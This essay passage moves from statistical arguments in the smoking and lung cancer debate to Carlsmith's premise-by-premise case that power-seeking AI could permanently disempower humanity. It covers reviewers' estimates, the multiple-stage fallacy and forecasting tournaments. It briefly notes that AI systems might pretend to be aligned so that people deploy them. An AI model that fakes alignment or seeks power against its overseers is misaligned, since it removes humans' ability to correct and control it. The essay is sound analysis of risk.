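- With any fixed assignment, she falls short by more than (1 − λ)ξ. Here ξ measures how much some audience member could still lose through ignorance after learning everything the experiment could reveal.

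Only the first loss shrinks as the experiment grows, so randomizing must be better once N exceeds 1/[(1 − λ)ξ]². If the experimenter gives herself and her audience equal weight, and ξ is 1/8 as in one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 256 people.

Assignments that only look random don't give the same protection. If researchers assign schools in alphabetical order, a sceptic can always suspect that the alphabet is related to something important. Experimenters who keep redrawing until the two groups look similar also lose some protection, though a modest number of redraws makes little difference in a large sample.

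The guarantee applies before the draw. Banerjee and colleagues note that the economist Maximilian Kasy instead assumed that the sceptic sees the assignment before choosing an objection to fit it, which makes randomizing useless. The guarantee is also about the quality of the decision, so audience members may still hold different beliefs afterwards. But a doubter who agreed to the procedure in advance can no longer object that the experimenter picked the groups to suit herself.

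### Cornfield's bound

Without a trial, defenders of the smoking theory had to show that a hidden cause was unlikely to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1959, *Smoking and lung cancer*, by Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, did this by calculating how strong such a cause would have to be. They took smokers' risk of lung cancer to be about nine times that of non-smokers.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene explains the whole difference. People with the gene have b times the cancer risk of people without it. Let p be the share of smokers who carry the gene and q the share of non-smokers who do. If we count the risk without the gene as 1, smokers have an average risk of 1 + p(b − 1), and non-smokers have an average risk of 1 + q(b − 1). The risk ratio is therefore

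R = [1 + p(b − 1)] / [1 + q(b − 1)]

Without the two 1s at the start, this would be p/q. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 makes it smaller, so R can't be larger than p/q. If R is 9, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every smoker carries it, no more than 11% of non-smokers can.

The gene must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least 9, because even if every smoker carried it and no non-smoker did, the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers would only equal the gene's effect on risk.

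These conditions are hard to meet. Even a gene that multiplied the risk by 20, and that 50% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carried, would by itself produce a risk ratio of only 3.6. Cornfield and colleagues had a risk ratio of about 60 for the heaviest smokers. To explain that, the gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

Fisher had said that the higher risk of heavy smokers added nothing to the evidence that smoking causes cancer, because any theory that explained why smokers get more cancer would also explain why heavy smokers get more still. He was right that a gene could produce this pattern, but the gene would have to become much more common with each step up in the number of cigarettes smoked.

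Schield (1999) argues in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* that the bound gives a minimum strength for any hidden common cause, or confounder. Critics could no longer defeat the smoking theory just by naming a possible confounder; they also had to argue that it was strong enough. Samuel Greenhouse, whom Schield quotes, adds that people would probably have noticed a factor this strongly linked to smoking before they noticed smoking's link to cancer.

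Cornfield and colleagues wrote that no such agent had been "found or suggested". Fisher had suggested a gene, but he had not identified one or estimated its strength. Readers can use the bound to see what they would have to believe about such an agent, but they still have to judge how likely that is, because the bound doesn't prove that no such agent exists.

### The E-value

Meeting both of Cornfield's conditions isn't enough to explain the whole risk ratio. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive a stricter limit that applies to any confounder or set of confounders. For a single gene, it follows from the formula above. Let a stand for p/q, the number of times more common the gene is among smokers. For given values of a and b, the risk ratio is highest when every smoker carries the gene, so that p is 1 and q is 1/a. Then

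R = ab / (a + b − 1)

A gene with a and b both equal to 9 can produce a risk ratio of at most 81/17, or 4.8. If a and b are equal, how large must they be to produce 9? Solving the equation gives

E = R + √[R(R − 1)]

which is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. VanderWeele and Ding later named this number the E-value. A confounder could be weaker in one respect if it were stronger in the other. For example, a gene that multiplied the risk by 60 would need to be only about 10.4 times as common among smokers.

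| Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers with the gene | Gene multiplies risk by | Risk ratio if smoking is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 11% | 9 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.9% | 17.5 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 5.7% | 17.5 | 9.0 |

The E-value has several weaknesses. It depends only on the risk ratio, so two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value even if strong confounders are common in one subject and rare in the other. It ignores bad measurements and unrepresentative samples. It can make a finding look too fragile, because in this example a gene of strength 17.5 could explain the association only if every smoker carried it. It can also make a finding look too secure, because several modest confounders might together explain an association that none of them could explain alone, and readers tend to consider them one at a time.

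People can also misuse the idea by dismissing every small risk ratio. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, quoted by Schield, complains that some came to regard only ratios above 3 as credible, a threshold that isn't in Cornfield's paper. A risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.4, so it is easier to think of a confounder that could explain it, but this doesn't mean that one does. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee was unsure whether smoking caused coronary heart disease, for which the ratio was much smaller than for lung cancer, but later research showed that it does.

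### Evidence that a gene could not easily explain

Someone who already thought a very strong smoking gene was plausible could accept Cornfield's algebra and remain unconvinced. Persuading that person required evidence that was more probable if smoking caused cancer than if a gene did. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, observes that Cornfield and colleagues compared the theories this way throughout their paper, although they did not calculate likelihood ratios.

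Some of the newer studies recruited healthy people and followed them for years. Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician at the Mayo Clinic, argued that the way people entered these studies could create a false link between smoking and death. Cornfield and colleagues replied that such a link should be strongest at the beginning of a study and fade over time, but the observed link was stronger in the later years.

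Another test was whether giving up smoking lowered the risk. Burney reports that people who gave up had a lower risk than those who continued, and that the risk was lowest for those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. Fisher thought a gene could explain this too, presumably because people without it would find it easier to stop. But since genes don't change when someone stops smoking, the people who had stopped longest ago would also have to be the least likely to carry the gene. Adding that assumption was the kind of "special pleading" Fisher had accused his opponents of when they tried to explain why pipes seemed safer than cigarettes.

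The rise in lung cancer was a bigger difficulty, because the disease had become far more common within a few decades and genes do not spread through a population that fast. Fisher answered that he had never meant the gene to explain the rise, which might have a different cause from the gap between smokers and non-smokers. He also pointed out that the disease was increasing faster among men, although smoking had increased faster among women. Doll replied that this overlooked the long delay between smoking and cancer. Men had taken up cigarettes earlier, so their cancers appeared earlier. When Doll and Richard Peto compared people of the right ages, the trends for both sexes fitted the smoking theory.

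According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, these trends led researchers to reject the gene theory. Trends are usually poor evidence of cause. Fisher cited a colleague's finding that Britain had more divorces in years when it imported more apples. But the rise in lung cancer was useful here because the gene theory could not explain it. Better evidence came too late to affect the debate. In 1996, a study of identical twins, who have the same genes, found more lung cancer among smokers than among their nonsmoking twins.

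### Working backwards to the prior

To derive his bound, Cornfield started from the doubter's conclusion and worked out what would have to be true to support it. Statisticians can do the same with priors. In a reverse-Bayes analysis, they choose a posterior and calculate which prior would lead to it, instead of going from prior to posterior as usual. They don't have to defend any particular prior, and readers can compare the calculated prior with their own. The British mathematician I.J. Good proposed the idea in 1950, and *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) reviews its later development.

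In the simplest case, a claim is either true or false and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of L. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a probability of p ends with odds of L × p/(1 − p). These are below 1 only if

p < 1/(1 + L)

So if L is 20, anyone who still thinks the claim is probably false must have started with a prior below 1/21, or 4.8%. To reach 95%, someone would need a prior of 19/(19 + L).

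| Likelihood ratio | Still below 50% only if the prior was below | Reaches 95% only if the prior was at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 83% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 49% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

An author who reports "this should convince you unless you started below 4.8%" gives doubters something specific to answer. Tom, who started at 0.1%, can reply that he did and explain why. Someone who started at 10% can't reasonably accept the likelihood ratio and still call the claim probably false.

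Matthews developed a version for measured effects, called the analysis of credibility, which calculates how firmly a sceptic must have believed that an effect was small to remain unconvinced. Doll and Hill's figures for men give smokers about 14 times the risk of non-smokers, with a 95% margin of error from about 3 to 59. By the method's usual approximation, this result is unconvincing only to someone who was already at least 95% sure that smokers' risk was between about 0.4 and 2.6 times that of non-smokers. The approximation is rough because only two of the men with cancer had never smoked. The method also deals only with chance, so it wouldn't have answered Fisher, who agreed that smokers got more cancer.

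To answer Fisher's objection, we need to compare smoking with a gene as the cause. If the gene is strong enough to meet the bound, the hospital figures fit both theories equally well and leave the odds between them unchanged. Suppose the evidence about trends and about people who stopped smoking is, taken together, 50 times more probable if smoking is the cause. Then anyone who still favours the gene must have thought, before seeing any of this evidence, that such a gene was more than 50 times as likely as smoking to be the cause. The 50 is only an illustration, and Fisher would have disputed it, but he would then have had to say which piece of evidence his theory explained better than his opponents thought.

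A reverse-Bayes analysis can't show that a sceptical prior is unreasonable. Jaynes's prior for telepathy was far below any threshold in the table, and he had good reasons for it. The method also requires both sides to agree on the likelihood ratio, and people who distrust the source won't.

### The opponent and the audience

Fisher never publicly accepted that smoking causes lung cancer, and Schield says Fisher never replied to Cornfield's algebra. Berkson also remained a critic. In 1977, Burch was still defending a genetic explanation in *The Biology of Cancer*. He argued that recorded lung cancer deaths had risen at the same time in both sexes, although women took up cigarettes about 30 years after men.

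The Medical Research Council accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1957, and the US Public Health Service did so in 1964. The Service's report, *Smoking and Health*, describes a duty to find out what the evidence showed and to act on it. In 1971 Britain's Royal College of Physicians rejected the theory that genes explained the link, giving the enormous rise in lung cancer deaths as its chief reason.

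Part of the disagreement was about how much proof was needed before acting. Fisher thought it perfectly rational for someone to give up smoking as insurance against a danger they couldn't assess, but he objected to alarming other people without proof. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, said that mathematical proof would never be possible, so it should be enough to have strong signs that smoking was dangerous and to find it highly improbable that something else was the main cause. Two people could give the smoking theory the same probability and still disagree about a public campaign, and more data on cancer would not have settled that disagreement.

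Cornfield and colleagues did not persuade Fisher, but they were also writing for doctors and officials who had to decide what to think. Many of these readers would have heard that a great statistician blamed a gene. They could follow the algebra and judge whether such a gene was likely, without first deciding whom to trust. Fisher made this easier by proposing a definite alternative. Cornfield and colleagues could calculate how common and how powerful a gene would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, which they could not have done for a vague suspicion.

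An author writing for an audience should answer the best opponent's actual objection, but shouldn't wait for the opponent to concede. Fisher may have been close to conceding. His former student Walter Bodmer visited him shortly before Fisher died in 1962, and told Doll that Fisher had come to accept smoking as a "co-factor" in lung cancer and had intended to say so publicly.

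## A case for AI risk divided into premises

Cornfield and colleagues could use death rates to calculate how strong a smoking gene would have to be, but people who argue about whether humans will lose control of future AI systems have no such figures. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to make the case for AI risk legible by dividing it into premises that readers could dispute one at a time. He gave each premise a probability, but said his main hope was to make debate more productive, not to push for a particular number.

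### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He calls a system aligned if it doesn't seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. He set a deadline of 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

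| By 2070 | Probability, if all earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
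| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for the fifth premise is not Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity. It is the probability he would give if he already knew that AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Because each figure assumes the earlier premises, he can multiply them:

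0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He also gave reasons that a reader could dispute. His 20% doubt about the second premise came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised programs will do the work without planning or strategic awareness. On the third, he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, but some systems might pretend to be aligned so that people would deploy them. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the defeat of humanity.

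Other researchers can use the same divisions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see which premise a piece of evidence affects.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell from it which ones he had changed his mind about.

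### Where the reviewers parted

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters, AI researchers and others to review a draft. Carlsmith collected twelve of their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* In 2023 he added the median answers of 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
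|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
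| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous academic | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

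The highest overall estimate is more than three million times the lowest. Some of the answers need careful interpretation because Soares used a shorter version of the argument and the anonymous academic may have misread the last premise. The superforecasters' figures are medians, so they don't have to multiply to 1%.

Nearly everyone who gave a probability for the second premise put it at 50% or more. The widest disagreements were about whether aligned systems are hard to build and whether people could stop the damage from growing. David Thorstad, for instance, was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will be possible, but his overall estimate was more than 200,000 times lower, mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. He wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power because power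 is useful for almost any goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he later set out five challenges to mathematical results that people cite in support of this claim.

The separate figures also show disagreements that don't appear in the totals. David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at about 2%, but Wallace mostly doubted that APS systems would exist by 2070, while the engineer mostly doubted that they would do major damage. If both became certain that such systems would exist by then and kept their other answers, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. Wallace's estimate would then be higher than Carlsmith's, which would be 8% on the same assumption.

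People who know which premise they disagree about can argue about something more specific. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that dangerous abilities could arrive suddenly. In his example, an AI that had worked out 90% of a design for microscopic machines would not have 90% of the power that working machines would give it. Carlsmith replied that technologies often start out crude and improve steadily, as aeroplanes did after early flights of a few hundred feet. Gradual progress would affect the later premises because people would have more chances to notice and correct failures.

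The exercise did not make the estimates converge. Carlsmith said he had moved his estimate only somewhat towards those of the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers without persuasive arguments. Some disagreements also involved what a premise meant. Soares used his own, broader idea of a dangerous system. Ben Garfinkel and Carlsmith exchanged long comments about what counts as planning, and Garfinkel thought they still had not understood each other.

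### Small differences multiplied

People can disagree moderately about every premise and enormously about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of six premises 50% ends up at 1.6%. At 80% for each, the result is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo are a real example:

| Premise | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 30% | 77% | 2.6 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
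| 3. Hard to align | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 4. Major damage | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 5. Loss of power | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 1.3 |
| All six multiplied | 0.4% | 44% | 108 |

No ratio is greater than 5, but multiplied together they make a hundredfold difference. If the two people settled the third premise in either direction, their overall estimates would still differ by a factor of about 22. So one successful argument may barely reduce the overall disagreement, even if it resolves everything they were discussing.

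### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities in this way at all. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance. When Trump had passed the first four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and describes three causes:

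- People don't change their view of the later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so adding stages keeps lowering the result.

The first problem can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will respond competently to dangerous AI. If they do, each of six premises independently has a 20% chance of being true, and if they don't, each has an 80% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The correct probability that all six are true is 13%, because if the first few come true, the response has probably been incompetent, and the others are likely to come true too. A careful forecaster would give the premises 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones are true.

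Carlsmith knew about these problems. His figures are conditional on the earlier premises, though he accepted that it may be hard to imagine learning that those premises are true. He also called the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

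Some of the reviewers' answers suggest how large the bias might be. Garfinkel was surprised that his figures came to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%, partly because he worried about the fallacy. These gaps are factors of about 5 and 1.5, far too small to explain how much the reviewers disagreed. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises and still got about 5%, while Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

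The multiplication is correct if the probabilities are properly conditional, so "fallacy" is a misleading name. Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was to work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had left out other routes to success because he thought they were much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter recalled that top forecasters in a large forecasting project had used the method all the time.

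The argument has since resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided its case into five stages and arrived at a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. He said he had explicitly assumed the earlier stages when estimating each one. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that this doesn't make the estimate reliable. For example, someone who modestly gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years would end up with a 63% chance of catastrophe. Harms also pointed out that the five stages leave out deliberate misuse of AI, to which the blogger gave 8%, about three times his figure for misalignment.

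Harms's example shows that dividing a claim into stages can also make a probability too high. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that listing alternative routes to an outcome can have the same effect. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the combined chance is below 10%.

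### Overrating a plausible story

People who don't multiply at all often make the opposite mistake and find a detailed story more likely than a simple one. In an experiment described in Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details*, 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support for local governments than to do one of those things. That is impossible, since two things can't happen together more often than either one happens. According to Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, statistical training made little difference in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments on this mistake.

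Carlsmith's method gives some protection against this because it requires a separate judgment of how doubtful each step is, whereas a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. He also had a more general worry, shared by many sceptics, that his whole scenario was "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

The two kinds of mistake bias the estimate in opposite directions, so it helps to make it twice, once by guessing the probability of the conclusion directly and once by multiplying the probabilities of the premises. If the results differ, a person can look for the reason. It also helps to reverse the argument and list what survival requires. Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. If survival depends on six steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 74%, but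 if catastrophe depends on six such steps, it is 26%.

### Disagreements in podcast interviews

Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the same report and answered similar questions. *Why They Disagree* instead used language models to look for premises in interviews from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two models separately extracted the premises behind each guest's conclusions, and a third combined their work. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for the disagreements that led to their other disagreements.

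On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. Disputes about present facts were rarer than expected, making up 19% of the root disagreements although facts were 39% of the premises. Beliefs about causes were the largest source of disagreement. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable. Soares and Carlsmith had argued about much the same thing.

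The causes of disagreement differed for other AI risks. Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs concerned forecasts. In the debate about AI companions, a third concerned values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. New evidence about loneliness may not settle that question.

About three-quarters of the conclusions in *Why They Disagree* depended on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. The models filled these in by assuming that the speaker was being coherent. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but a chain can be a fair account of what someone said without being the reason they believe the conclusion. The paper doesn't claim otherwise, and this weakness matters for any attempt to study people's stated reasons.

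### Judgements that people can't explain

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that this problem limits what legible arguments can do. His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. It chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations, which it could show to a person. But it also relies on a neural network to estimate how promising a position is, and nobody can easily trace that estimate back to the enormous number of earlier games it draws on.

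Kulveit thinks human experts similarly reach a conclusion through trained intuition and then produce an argument for it. If someone refutes the argument, the expert may keep the conclusion, because it never depended on the argument. Or the expert may give up a sound judgement because the only reason they could put into words was a bad one. A Go master who played only moves he could justify would play worse. Kulveit also worried that demanding explicit reasons would encourage people to invent them.

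In Carlsmith's report, the 65% for the first premise comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend there. He wrote that his overall estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. A critic could refute one of his stated reasons and hardly change his estimate. But he also said that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that any of the premises was false. If so, the premises are cruxes even though he can't fully explain the probabilities.

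Readers raised several objections to Kulveit's argument. One was that nobody has had the kind of practice at preventing an AI catastrophe that Go masters have had at Go. Masters have won many games, so they have had many chances to improve their intuition, and a novice has good reason to trust it. Kulveit answered that people can judge an AI safety researcher's record of original arguments, roughly as they would judge a philosopher's. That is a weaker check, because an argument can impress people for years without anyone finding out whether its conclusion is true. Another reader worried about people who appeal to their track record when their argument is unclear, and to their argument when their track record is poor.

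Kulveit thought society as a whole would benefit from more transparent reasoning. He advised people to say when a conclusion rests on intuition and what experience trained that intuition, such as having played Go at national level, so that the listener can decide how much weight to give the conclusion. One reader suggested comparing the predictions that different intuitions lead to. Similarly, someone who doubted AlphaGo's move could choose another and play the game out against it, which would show that their move was worse without explaining why. To test intuitions about AI risk this way, people would need to find disagreements about events that will happen soon.

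### Legible to whom?

An argument also has to be legible to the people who will act on it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or they overlook it. He expects leaders to hold back an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem. Solving a legible problem may therefore do harm, because leaders lose their reason to wait even though illegible problems remain. On this view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

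The weak point is the assumption that leaders will wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. If leaders go ahead despite problems they understand, solving those problems is still useful, but explaining more problems to them may not delay anything.

Another commenter called legibility "a two-place word", meaning that an argument is always legible to somebody in particular. People who already worry about AI may understand a danger well enough to want development to stop, while voters and officials have never followed the argument. Carlsmith's premises were legible to reviewers who had the time and training to work through a long report. A minister might need an explanation of the same danger with fewer unfamiliar steps.

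When readers asked Wei Dai for an example of an illegible problem, he hesitated because he expected most people to misunderstand it or think it wasn't real. He later published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, and said it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining them all to the people who matter. One of his hopes is that future AI advisers will understand the problems, but leaders would then have to decide whether to trust advice they couldn't check.

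## Forecasters and AI experts who did not converge

Carlsmith did not ask his reviewers to argue with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice asked people who disagree to do so. In 2022 it held a tournament in which people tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. In 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and gave them eight weeks to find out why.

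### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

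The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Yet *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the two groups often agreed about what AI would soon be able to do.

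Some readers thought the discussion had been too shallow to be a fair test. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months spent on a dozen topics was too little time to absorb those arguments. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, better-informed people with more time should have moved closer to agreement.

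### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, nine of them superforecasters. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

The sceptics read background material and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

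The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Here this meant extinction, or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. Carlsmith's definition was broader, because it also covered a future in which people survive but have permanently lost power, so his figures aren't directly comparable with these:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
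|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups' median odds differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and they could have seen that reaction without joining the project. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like a sceptic's argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, a sixth did so only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

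Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of agreement: the two sides might have failed to understand each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things to happen in the longer run, or disagreed about how to reason about the future in general.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case in almost the same way. The sceptics could also describe the concerned participants' case, which was that AI was improving faster than expected, that nobody knew how to align it, and that companies had incentives to be careless.

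The concerned group's list began with the argument that survival, too, requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics left this argument out when they described the concerned position. The omission matters because the argument directly answers the sceptics' favourite one. However, only one participant seems to have put it in the survey, so few people may have pressed it on the sceptics.

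Listing someone's arguments is also only a modest test of understanding them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides said the others had misunderstood them. Still, Alexander's explanation looks much weaker after a median of 80 hours than it did after the tournament, because the sceptics knew the arguments and did not find them convincing.

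### Cruxes and double crux

The project's main task was to find cruxes that people could check by 2030. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian training organisation, teaches a well-known technique for finding cruxes called double crux. Each person looks for facts that would change their mind about the disputed claim, and together they look for one that would change both their minds. They can then investigate that fact instead of repeating their conclusions.

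Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a nearly perfect double crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030 they will almost completely agree, whether or not the growth happens.

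Real cruxes are rarely so decisive, so the institute needed a way to compare weaker ones. Participants estimated how likely an event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened. Their estimate if it didn't happen could then be calculated, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise that to 0.5% after an event with a 10% chance. The event happening contributes 10% × 0.5%, or 0.05%, to the average. The other 0.05% must come from the 90% chance that it doesn't happen, so the sceptic's estimate in that case must be 0.05%/0.9, or about 0.056%.

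The same arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect to be persuaded. Someone who thinks a claim has a 0.1% chance of being true can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. If they thought such evidence was more likely than that, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

### The value of information

An event can be a poor crux because it would change little or because it is very unlikely. The value of information combines these two considerations. Let u be a person's present estimate of the risk and c the chance they give the event. Let u₁ be their estimate if the event happens and u₀ their estimate if it doesn't. Then

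value of information = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

where D(v, u) = v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log[(1 − v)/(1 − u)]

D measures how much a forecaster should expect their log score to improve if they replace the old estimate u with the new estimate v, and v is correct. The log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Jaynes used the same expression to measure how strongly Mrs Stewart's hit rate counted against luck. Because D uses logarithms, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%.

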